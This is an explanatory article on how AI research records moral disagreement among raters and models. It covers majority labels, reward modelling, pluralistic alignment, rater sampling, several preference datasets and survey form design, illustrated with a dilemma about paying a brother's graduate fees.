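# Eliciting and recording moral disagreement from AI systems and human raters

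## What it means to record moral disagreement

Recording moral disagreement means keeping the different answers that people or AI systems give to a contested moral question, along with their reasons, instead of combining them into one answer. The practice matters in AI research because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from human judgements. Companies and researchers pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge whether a comment is hateful or which of two replies is better. Their answers are called labels. Raters often disagree, and dataset builders usually reduce their answers to one label or score per item before anyone trains or tests a model on the data.

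*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge it. One post asks whether the writer was wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Suppose 100 people are asked whether it is acceptable to refuse, and 60 say yes and 40 say no.

### What a single label or score leaves out

The most common way to combine the answers is to keep only the one most raters gave, called the majority label. Here the label is "acceptable", which leaves no record of the 40 people who said no or of how close the vote was. Votes of 100 to 0 and 51 to 49 would have produced the same label. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of judgements about everyday conduct, has real examples. On one item, all five raters thought that ordering more food than everyone else when someone else was paying was less ethical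 than threatening a harasser at the poker table. On another, three raters thought it worse to make a roommate pay for eating the household's food, and two thought it worse to be hurt that a friend had had an abortion. Each item gets one label. *Scruples* also lists the votes, but anyone who trains a model on the labels alone treats the 5–0 and 3–2 results as equally settled.

An average of yes-or-no answers preserves the split between raters, but only for readers who know how it was calculated. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, a mean of 0.6 is the share of people who said yes. The mean would also be 0.6 if 100 people each rated the refusal 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case they all mildly approve and there is no disagreement. It would be the same again if three raters out of five said yes, so it doesn't show how many people were asked. A reader who takes 0.6 as a score may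 infer a mild shared opinion that perhaps none of the people who answered yes or no holds.

### How raters' answers reach a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways raters' judgments enter a language model's training. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, raters choose between two answers to the same query, and developers fit a reward model that turns those choices into numerical scores, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

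The standard formula for the reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at logistic(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores and the logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose reply A tells the user it is fine not to pay for the brother, reply B tells the user it is not, and every rater picks the reply that matches their own view. If the developers keep all 100 choices, 60 for A and 40 for B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41. If they keep only the majority choice, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice, the data contain a single comparison, won by A, and fitting makes the gap much wider.

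Keeping every choice is better, but it does not by itself protect the minority view. A still scores higher than B, and a chatbot tuned only to raise its score would give reply A every time. The formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out. In the case of the brother, it treats the 100 raters as identical, each with a 60% chance of choosing A, when they actually fall into two camps. Raters can also be language models, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) counts among the sources of preferences, so one model's moral leanings can pass into another's training.

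Testing is simpler. Researchers give a model a set of items, each with one "gold" label, and count the matches. A model that calls the refusal acceptable scores a full point, while one that reports a split of about 60 to 40 scores nothing or causes the marking script to fail. The gold label also depends partly on chance, since five raters drawn at random from this population would return a majority for "not acceptable" in about 32% of draws. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and evaluated on combined labels may end up reproducing a majority perspective. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, found that most papers introducing methods for learning from disagreement still graded those methods against single labels.

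Researchers had understandable reasons for using a single label, though. Plank accepts that a majority vote makes sense for a question such as whether a picture contains a bird, because people agree so heavily on the answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recounts that early research on computers and language dealt mostly with tasks that seemed to be of this type. Experts supplied the labels, and if two experts differed, researchers assumed that one had made a mistake. The field later moved to crowds of online workers and to questions such as whether a comment is toxic, but it kept the old procedure of settling on one label per item. A single answer makes training and scoring easy, and researchers had long treated high agreement as proof that the data were good.

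### The parts of a moral view

A yes or no is weak evidence of what someone thinks, so a record of a moral view includes the verdict, the reasons for it, its strength, and the conditions on which it depends.

Two people among the 60 may say yes for different reasons. One believes that adults owe their siblings nothing. The other believes that siblings do owe each other help, and says yes only because this brother can easily borrow the money. Although they give the same verdict, the second person probably has more in common with many of the 40 than with the first. The data from Russo and colleagues are valuable here because they pair each verdict with a free-text rationale, though the reason a person states may not be what moved them.

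A record of moral disagreement should include how strongly people hold their views, because a simple count misdescribes a dispute in which 60 people barely lean one way and 40 are outraged. In MultiPref, one of the datasets of chatbot replies that Zhang and colleagues studied, raters mark whether the reply they prefer is significantly or only slightly better. Indifference should also be recorded separately, because a hundred people who each value two options equally produce the same average as a hundred people split evenly between them. Xu and colleagues separate the first case, which is a tie, from disagreement between people.

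In a study from *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), a stranger offers a man named Hank money to paint a neighbour's mailbox blue. The experimenters varied the amount and asked 60 people per version whether it would be acceptable for Hank to do it. This design treats the size of the offer as something the verdict may depend on. A bare "yes" about the brother can likewise depend on unstated conditions, such as an earlier promise or money that the parents left for both children's education.

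Records of moral judgments easily lose the conditions those judgments depend on. Commenters on the Reddit forum can judge that the writer is at fault, that the writer is not at fault, that everyone is at fault, that no one is, or that the post gives too little information. Russo and colleagues keep only "at fault" and "not at fault", which by their count make up 98.6% of verdicts, although the separate shares they report, 27% and 63%, add up to 90%. The excluded verdicts may be few, but they include "too little information", which is the answer a person would give if their view depended on something the post left out.

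### What "view" can mean for a model

A language model can produce a verdict on request, along with reasons, a strength and conditions. The word "view" has a narrower meaning for a model than for a person. It means a pattern of answers that persists when someone repeats or rewords the question, and it does not imply that the model believes anything or has experiences.

Models differ in their answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models and lists 21 scenarios on which at least one gave a different verdict when answering instantly. In the footbridge case, where pushing one person to their death would stop a trolley from killing several, only Gemini answered "permissible". On a dilemma about a self-driving car, every model except Claude answered "permissible". The published answers also vary with circumstances. The verdict is "permissible"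 for a working-class parent whose pay is late, but "not permissible" for a middle-class professional who simply does not pay at the supermarket.

It takes repeated answers of this kind to establish a view. Even a consistent verdict can mislead, because it doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of organisational decisions, reports that in one domain models reached similar accuracy in their outputs but differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. A record of only the verdicts would have made those models look equivalent.

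### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the brother question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways the chatbot's behaviour could fairly reflect a divided public.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A reply is Overton-pluralistic if it sets out all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Because 40% of people hold the minority verdict about the brother, both verdicts are reasonable, and the reply has to include both.

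A model with steerable pluralism can answer from a perspective it is instructed to take. If it is told to answer as someone who puts family duty first, its reply should follow from that outlook. Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer about as often as a stated population does, or P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x), where x is the question, y an answer, M the model and H the human population. If 60% of the population says yes to a question and 40% says no, the chatbot should say yes in about 60 of 100 separate conversations and no in about 40.

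A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A chatbot that always writes two fair paragraphs, one for each side, is Overton-pluralistic, but when limited to a single word it might answer "acceptable" 100 times out of 100, far from the population's 60–40 split. A chatbot that answers yes to 60 users and no to 40 matches that split, but each user sees only one side. If it keeps the same mix when users tell it to put family duty first, it isn't steerable either. Another chatbot might follow every assigned outlook faithfully but always answer yes when none is assigned. Sorensen and colleagues caution that Overton and distributional pluralism may be at odds in a single model.

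A model can also match the overall frequencies while making large mistakes about groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows this with a made-up case that can be adapted to the brother example. Suppose half of the 100 people are eldest children, 80% of whom say yes, and half are younger siblings, 40% of whom say yes, so 60 people say yes in all. A model that predicts 40% for the eldest children and 80% for the younger siblings still gets the total right but is badly wrong about both groups. Matching frequencies also doesn't show that the model has recovered people's reasons.

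Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to each kind of pluralism. Presenting every side can make a weak position look as well supported as a strong one, though a model might reduce this problem by stating how much support each answer has. Steering a model toward a group's views can lead it to stereotype that group. A model that matches how common each opinion is in a population will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people there hold it, and somebody must first decide which population to match.

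### From noise to signal to an end in itself

These definitions assume that disagreement is worth representing, which researchers did not always think. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters' labels, as distinct from labeling errors. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Whether opposing views on a moral question can all hold is itself contentious, since many raters on each side of a 60–40 split will think the other side is mistaken, and one side may be right. A record can leave that question open because it only has to report accurately what people answered and why.

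Xu and colleagues describe three stages in how researchers have treated variation among raters. At first, researchers treated it as noise and tried to remove it. Then some began to treat it as information about the item and the raters that a model could learn from. One of their examples comes from a task once considered objective. A hundred raters read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said that it follows, 17 that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one that it conflicts. The 17 arguably noticed something about how the two phrases relate. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites work in which models trained on such variation better reflected the range of human readings.

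Rating data can partly show how much of the disagreement is noise. Zhang and colleagues obtained individual raters' answers for two datasets of preferences between chatbot replies, and found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these cases by hand and found that errors in the replies, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. These results are strong evidence against the noise theory for chatbot preferences, but weaker evidence about moral disagreement, because disagreements over matters such as a reply's length are not moral ones.

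The signal argument is also conditional, because it gives a reason to keep minority answers only if they improve the model. Xu and colleagues want to go further and treat preserving variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They argue that people's values differ and enter chatbots partly through preference datasets, and that chatbots can now shape people's decisions and political beliefs. In their view, a dataset that flattens these differences in values creates an artificial consensus, which is a fault whether or not accuracy suffers.

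Sorensen and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiments, and the argument for intrinsic value is its least developed part. Several of the benefits it lists, such as transparency and more representative models, are again means to other ends. The paper relies instead on political philosophers, from Tocqueville to Rawls, who defended accepting competing values. A reader could reject that tradition and still hold that someone who asks 100 people a question should report what they answered.

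### The case for a single answer

Some disagreement is error, as when raters misread instructions, click the wrong button or stop paying attention. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what each rater believes the right label to be from how consistently the rater expresses that belief. If everyone thought the refusal acceptable and 10% of them misclicked, the record would show a 90–10 split, with a minority made up entirely of mistakes. A unanimous population would need an error rate of 40% to produce a 60–40 split, which is hard to believe for a short question in plain words. With 10% errors in both directions, a recorded 60–40 split corresponds to a true split of 62.5 to 37.5. These calculations are not enough to tell whether a particular rater made an error or really disagreed. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not class variation in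 advance as either noise or signal, which seems a sensible default.

Some uses call for one answer. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a social media company that needs its moderation model to apply one content policy consistently. They distinguish descriptive labelling, where raters give their own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, where raters apply a belief that the guidelines spell out. To compare the two, they had three groups of 20 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.20 among raters who judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.15 among raters given only a short definition, and 0.78 among raters given detailed criteria.

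Detailed rules produce consistent labels, and they state the chosen belief in writing so that people can object to it. But they produce this consistency by asking raters whether a text meets the criteria instead of whether they think it is hateful. A rater may apply the criteria and still think them wrong, so the 0.78 is not evidence that anyone changed their mind about what is hateful. Applying rules also still takes judgement, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may differ even in criminal law.

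Making a single decision doesn't rule out keeping a full record of the disagreement behind it. Xu and colleagues give the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority but formally record the dissents, so that later cases can draw on the minority's reasoning. The case of the brother also requires a single decision, since somebody either pays or does not. Whoever decides can use a recorded 60–40 split to reach a verdict of "acceptable", under whatever rule they choose, but nobody can recover the split from the verdict alone. This is probably the best argument for keeping the record, and it doesn't depend on whether disagreement is good in itself.

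Recording disagreement costs money, as Xu and colleagues concede. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens of raters per item, if not hundreds, and they mention one project that collected judgements from 641 people on only 15 examples.

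## Choosing whom to ask, how many people, and about which cases

Anyone who wants dozens of raters per item must first decide whose beliefs those raters should represent. Researchers can't say what share of people think it acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school until they specify which people they mean. The population could be all adults in the world, the adults of one country, a subgroup such as eldest children, or people affected by such refusals, such as those who have paid for a relative's degree or hoped a relative would pay for theirs.

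### Stating the population

Each of these populations has its own true share, and a study that estimates one of them has not estimated the others. Wu and Bodhwani write the link between a population and the groups inside it as a weighted sum:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y an answer, g a group, and w_g the fraction of the population that belongs to the group. In the earlier example, 80% of eldest children and 40% of younger siblings said yes, which gave 60% overall for groups of equal size. If eldest children make up three quarters of the population, 70% say yes overall, even though the answers within each group haven't changed. The formula works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group, so the groups can't be, say, eldest children and parents, since some people are both.

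The people affected are usually the hardest to sample. No census lists them, and deciding who counts as affected is already a moral judgement. A national sample counts everyone's answers equally but may include almost no one who is affected. If 2% of a country's adults have been in the brother's position, a panel of 100 will include about two of them. Researchers who care about that group have to recruit it separately and report its answers separately.

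Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of raters matters, using ratings of 21 chatbots from samples built to match the US and UK censuses. They repeatedly drew a small group, took the chatbot that the group rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a chatbot that the wider population liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the whole population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average than representative groups did, but they left non-white participants worse off, which the average alone would not show.

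### How many raters

A small panel can miss a common view. If a fraction p of the population holds a view, and n raters are drawn at random, the chance that none of them holds it is (1 − p)^n. A view held by 30% of people is therefore missing from 34% of items with three raters, 17% with five and 3% with ten. For a view held by 10%, a panel needs 29 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05.

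A single dissenting answer is weak evidence because it might be a misclick. A study needs 46 raters to have a 95% chance that at least two of them will express a view held by 10% of people.

Estimating how common a view is takes more people than detecting that it exists. The usual 95% margin of error on a share is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 70/30 split, that is about 40 percentage points either way with five raters, 9 points with 100, and 3 points with roughly 900. The formula is crude for a panel of five, where the only possible shares are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, but exact probabilities also show that so small a panel is unreliable. Five random raters would all hold the majority view 17% of the time, and most of them would hold the minority view about 16% of the time.

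All of this assumes that the raters are drawn at random from the stated population. If a recruitment website has few older users, and older people see family duty differently, recruiting more raters from the same website will narrow the margin of error without reducing the bias.

Margins of error are wider within subgroups. If the designers divide a panel of 120 people into 12 equal groups by age and ethnicity, each group has ten members and the margin of error on a 70/30 split within a group is 28 points. Money is the other constraint. The 36,400 ratings that would give 350 items 104 raters each could instead give 7,280 items five raters each. The second plan covers far more situations and is probably better for training a model to recognise clear cases, but it is a poor way to record divided ones. Starting with five raters and adding more wherever they disagree is a sensible compromise,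 though it will still miss about one in six of the items on which 30% of people dissent.

### How four datasets found their raters

| Dataset | Built by | People | Judgements per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Aroyo and colleagues | 173, US and India | 60–70 | 990 chats in which people provoked a chatbot |
| DICES-350 | Aroyo and colleagues | 123, US | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 350 chats of the same kind |
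| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 1 | 8,011 conversations that participants started |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 3,603, five countries | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | pre-set prompts and participants' own |
| PLURAL | Agarwal and colleagues | 2,000 survey respondents, 20 countries | none directly | dilemmas that language models wrote from survey answers |

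In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much people differ over whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Most projects at the time used three to five raters per conversation. For DICES-350, they sought equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories, and every rater judged every conversation. In-house safety experts judged the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. A dataset that used only experts or only the crowd would have missed this difference.

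PRISM recruited people from many countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Kirk and colleagues aimed for UK and US samples that matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere so that no single country would dominate its region. Each person chatted with several language models and rated the replies. Because people wrote their own prompts, each prompt usually has only one rater, so PRISM can show which kinds of people like which models but rarely how a population splits on a given question. Sometimes many people happened to ask the same thing, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People in these clusters still differed over which replies they preferred.

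*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticises PRISM on two counts. First, more than 65% of PRISM's participants are white and more than 40% come from the US or UK. Kirk and colleagues largely concede this, saying that their sample skews white, Western and educated. It also contains only English speakers. Second, PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record which generic chatbot reply people liked, which need not reveal the values behind the choice. This seems half right. The replies are weaker in this respect, but the prompts are full of moral content because PRISM asked participants to spend four of their six conversations on their values or on controversial matters.

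Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled two populations for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset. For an opinion survey, the polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to represent the adult population. The dataset was meant to represent only people in those countries who use generative AI, while the survey also covered people who don't.

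The team openly reports several problems with recruitment. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. All raters needed some English to read the instructions, which probably kept out people with less schooling. The team ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then chose a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education and warn readers not to treat the subset as fully representative.

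*PLURAL* uses existing survey answers instead of recruiting people. Agarwal and colleagues start from the Integrated Values Survey, in which trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries, typically at least 1,200 per country. They keep 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and sample 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching sex, age and education. Language models then turn each person's answers into dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the answers and one that does not, for a total of about 500,000 sets. A hundred people per country is enough to match the demographics, but it gives the 9-point margin of error worked out above on any one question, compared with under 3 points for the full survey.

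Nobody in the survey saw these dilemmas, so the dataset depends on the models having correctly predicted what each person would prefer. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in several ways. In a five-country comparison, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated replies, against 20% by chance. Respondents within a country also differed from one another about as much in the replies as in the survey answers. Most of the signal in the survey answers therefore remains in the replies, but some of it may come from associations the models had learned about groups such as elderly Japanese men, because the models that wrote the replies were also given each person's demographic profile.

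The team next trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of the five countries. They compared the models' answers with GLOBE, an independent study of values among middle managers. Training brought each model closer to its country's profile, cutting the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan also judged which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. They had an estimated 66% chance of choosing the trained model over the original, though in Brazil the advantage could have been luck. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the chance was only 57%, and the advantage was statistically significant only in India. These tests used the 36 prompts on which the models differed most, so they probably overstate the difference a user would notice. But as a group, the models kept only about 18% of the variation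 that separates the countries in GLOBE.

### What demographic labels can check

Labels such as age, sex and country let researchers see who is missing. Zhang and colleagues could tell from them that their Indian sample had too many men. The labels in DICES-350 also show that quality control affected groups unevenly. The 19 raters removed for hasty or uniform answers included 6 of the panel's 29 Black raters and none of its 22 Latino raters.

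Demographics are a poor substitute for asking people what they think. Among Community Alignment's US raters, 32.8% placed themselves on the political left and 16.8% on the right. In the subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, 33.7% were on the left and 14.5% on the right, so balancing the demographics made the political imbalance slightly larger. Anyone who wants a panel with a range of moral views has to measure those views directly, for instance with a few survey questions before the task.

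Country labels can be a poor guide to any single answer, even though a classifier can guess them from survey answers almost nine times in ten. The classifier uses a person's answers to the whole questionnaire, and many small national differences can add up to a confident guess even when no one answer is a good clue. In their own survey of everyday chatbot requests, Zhang and colleagues found similar spreads of values in all five countries and wide differences within each. They suspect this is because they asked about travel plans and wedding toasts, while the older surveys asked about God and abortion. The brother question falls somewhere between the two, and it would be rash to predict someone's answer to it from their nationality. Wu and Bodhwani similarly conclude that demographic attributes are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and least defensible as a guide to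 what its members believe.

### Giving raters something to disagree about

Raters who compare chatbot replies can only express differences that the replies contain. Suppose a user asks about the brother, and all four candidate replies say that it is fine not to pay. The 40 people who disagree will pick the politest or clearest reply, so the dataset will record their preference about style but not their moral disagreement.

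Zhang and colleagues show that this happens routinely. They used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People in the five countries chose among replies to everyday prompts, selected to represent the ends and middle of a scale, and their choices varied widely. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by newer versions. The models' English replies fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, a range that covers only 41% of the people surveyed.

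The usual way to produce candidates is to ask one or more models for several independent replies. When the team did this with sets of four, on average only 15% of sets included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, because a model can phrase the same outlook in many ways.

Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which one reply makes similar replies less likely. A single prompt can do this by asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". This raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. For the opening turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three replies this way and a fourth in the ordinary way. The instructions required each reply to be self-contained and to omit openings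 that announce a perspective, so that raters could not vote for a label.

To test whether the change mattered for training, the team built three versions of PRISM with different candidate replies and had an AI judge pick the reply closer to a given value. They trained models on these choices and compared them with the original models. A win rate of 50% means the model learned nothing. For traditional values, one standard training method applied to Llama 3.1 8B reached 49% with independent replies from a single model, 56% with PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and 81% with replies from the new method. The same judge supplied the training choices and the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how human raters would have chosen. It does show that consistent preferences are hard to learn from replies that barely differ in values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that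 their method recovers preferences in general is weaker, because they tested only these two scales.

At 60% coverage, two sets in five still have no traditional reply, and the model alone determines which values count as diverse. For a study of one moral question, it seems safer to write down the positions first (pay, refuse, pay under certain conditions) and check by hand that each appears. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues also invited participants to describe a better reply when none of the candidates suited them, which is an easy way to find positions nobody on the research team had thought of.

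### Choosing the cases

Researchers can invent a dilemma, take one from a forum, or have participants write about something that matters to them. The choice affects what kind of disagreement researchers find.

Invented dilemmas allow the most control. An experimenter can change one fact, such as the sum offered to Hank for painting the mailbox, and see whether the verdicts change. But whoever writes the dilemma decides in advance which facts are relevant. Someone choosing in real life whether to pay for a brother knows whether he repaid the last loan. Raters reading a three-line story have to fill that in for themselves, and some of their disagreement may come from imagining different brothers. When a language model writes the dilemmas, its assumptions about what a moral problem looks like also affect the wording. Agarwal and colleagues admit that their model-written dilemmas occasionally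 include culturally irrelevant details.

Forum posts, like those Russo and colleagues used to build their Moral Dilemma Dataset, are richer in detail but give only one party's account of the quarrel. Most verdicts in that data clear the writer. Perhaps most writers were in the right, or perhaps they told the story well; we can't tell which from the posts alone. People also probably don't post quarrels that seem too dull or too shameful. The judges are whoever reads the forum, so they aren't a sample of a stated population, and they often see earlier comments before voting, so their votes aren't fully independent.

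Prompts that participants write themselves are the best evidence of what people care about, but they vary with the instructions. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two on an issue that divides their community. Participants discussed recipes and travel under the first instruction, and abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict under the last. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Researchers who compare American and Kenyan ratings are therefore partly comparing replies on different subjects. The models' rankings also changed with the instruction. For example, zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in open-ended ones.

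Community Alignment combines pre-set prompts, which many people rated in common, with prompts that participants wrote themselves. A language model generated the pre-set prompts under instructions that ruled out politics, physical and mental health, hate speech and human rights. The dataset therefore has the fewest shared answers on the questions where moral disagreement is likely to be sharpest. The team also favoured kinds of request that had divided people in its survey. That is a reasonable use of money, but it means the rate of disagreement in the dataset is not the rate in ordinary chatbot use. The same is true of any collection filtered for controversy.

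A better design for moral questions would let participants supply the cases, then show a selection of them, unchanged, to one panel drawn from the stated population. For example, someone who refused to pay for a brother and a brother who was refused could each write an account, and the same 100 people could judge both. If the split moves from 60–40 to 45–55 between the two accounts, some of the disagreement depended on who told the story. The order of the accounts and the form of the answers also matter.

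## Asking people for judgements and reasons

Each question on a form can influence later answers. A rater who has read a list of possible reasons may adopt one of them, and a rater who has seen how other people voted may move towards the majority view. The safest order is to get a private verdict first, then ask how strongly the rater holds it, why they hold it, and what would change it.

### A form for the brother question

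A researcher could put the question to each of the 100 people like this:

*Dana's younger brother has a place at a graduate school and asks her to pay the fees. She could pay without hardship, and he could borrow the money. She has never promised to help. She refuses.*

1. Is it acceptable for Dana to refuse? Choose one.
   - Acceptable
   - Not acceptable
   - It depends on something the story leaves out
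   - Neither: I see strong reasons on both sides and can't choose
   - Neither: I see little reason to say one or the other
   - I reject the question
2. If you gave a verdict, how much does the matter mean to you, from 1 (hardly anything) to 7 (a great deal)? How sure are you of your answer, from 1 to 7?
3. Why did you answer as you did? Use your own words. If you chose "it depends", say what it depends on and what you would answer in each case. If you rejected the question, say what is wrong with it.
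4. (On a new page.) Which of these played a part in your answer? Tick any that did, and mark the most important.
   - Family members should help one another
   - Adults are responsible for their own education
   - Dana's money is hers to spend
   - Her brother has another way to pay
   - Something else
5. What one fact, if it were different, would change your answer? Would it change if Dana had promised to pay, if he had paid for her degree, or if no bank would lend to him?
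6. Would you still give the answer you gave to question 1? Both answers stay on the record.

The free-text question comes before the list because the list suggests reasons. Question 2 has two parts because a person can be quite certain that a wrong is trivial.

The form separates the last four options in question 1 because they are easy to confuse. Someone who chooses "it depends" wants another fact, while someone who chooses "neither" has the facts and still can't decide. A rater might reject the question because, in their family, income belongs to everyone and Dana has no money of her own to withhold. That is a moral view, and a yes-or-no form would not record it. Some raters may use these options to avoid thinking, but the follow-up in question 3 makes opting out as much work as answering.

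The extra options can change the result. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 now choose "acceptable", 28 "not acceptable", 15 "it depends", and 9 one of the "neither" options, while 3 reject the question. Among those who gave a verdict, the split is still about 62 to 38, but neither verdict has a majority of all 100 people.

### What each answer format preserves

| Format | What it keeps | What it loses |
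|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The verdict | Strength, reasons, conditions, inability to decide |
| Graded scale | The verdict and its degree | Reasons and conditions; the meaning of a middle answer |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two options the person ranks higher | Whether either option is acceptable, and usually how far apart they are |
| Free text | Reasons, conditions, objections to the question | Easy counting |

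Pairwise comparison is the usual format for collecting ratings to train chatbots, but it is less suited to moral questions than it seems because it records only which option a rater thinks is better. A rater may think that openly refusing to pay is better than promising to pay and then backing out, but still think both are wrong.

Comparisons also leave out how much better one option is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no training method that relies only on such choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other is better on two other prompts by 0.2 each and so wins two of the three comparisons. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better reply. Five raters did this for over 25,000 pairs of replies and reported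 that naming a sum made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10% longer.

Money is a poor scale for moral views. A rater with little money who finds Dana's refusal shameful may name a smaller sum than a rich rater who is slightly annoyed by it. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each rater's sums by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary). This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. A seven-point scale is cruder and has a similar problem, because people use the numbers differently. If each rater judges several cases, an analyst can at least see how that person uses the scale.

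Forced choices also hide conflict within a single person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities that can conflict. People may be undecided because both options have a strong claim on them, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers, or because they have no reason to prefer either, as with an old sandwich and a plastic bag. A forced choice makes both kinds of indecision look like ordinary preferences. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately, even when a single "undecided" option covered both kinds. The simulations show only how much reporting indecision could help if real raters do it as the model assumes.

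Flanigan and Si also describe priorities that no single comparison can reveal. A rater might accept Dana's refusal but object to a family in which brothers get their fees paid and sisters do not. Because that objection concerns the pattern across cases, the rater can't express it through a verdict on Dana alone, but can explain it in free text if they think to mention it.

Free text takes time and expertise to read and sort into categories. Language models could do the sorting, but according to *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), a study of German survey answers, the conditions under which they do it well are not yet understood. A form with both a checklist and free text lets the researcher count answers and check whether the categories fit.

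### Neutral answers in a Montreal study

A project in Montreal let raters answer neutrally but then had trouble using those answers. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describes LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), a dataset built with 30 community organisations to teach an image generator what residents want from public spaces. Eighteen people compared pairs of generated street scenes. For each pair, they saw three of six criteria, such as comfort or inclusivity, and moved a slider from −1 (strongly prefer the left image) to +1 (strongly prefer the right), with 0 as neutral.

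The training method needed one winner per pair, so the team chose the image that won on most of the three criteria. They did not use neutral comparisons as positive examples. If a resident puts the slider at −0.1 for comfort, −0.1 for invitingness and +0.9 for inclusivity, the left image wins two to one, although the resident's only strong preference is for the right image.

Residents later compared images from the trained generator with images from the original one. In 2,100 comparisons, they preferred the trained version 700 times and the original 300 times, and they were neutral 1,100 times. They therefore preferred the trained version in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but in only a third of all comparisons.

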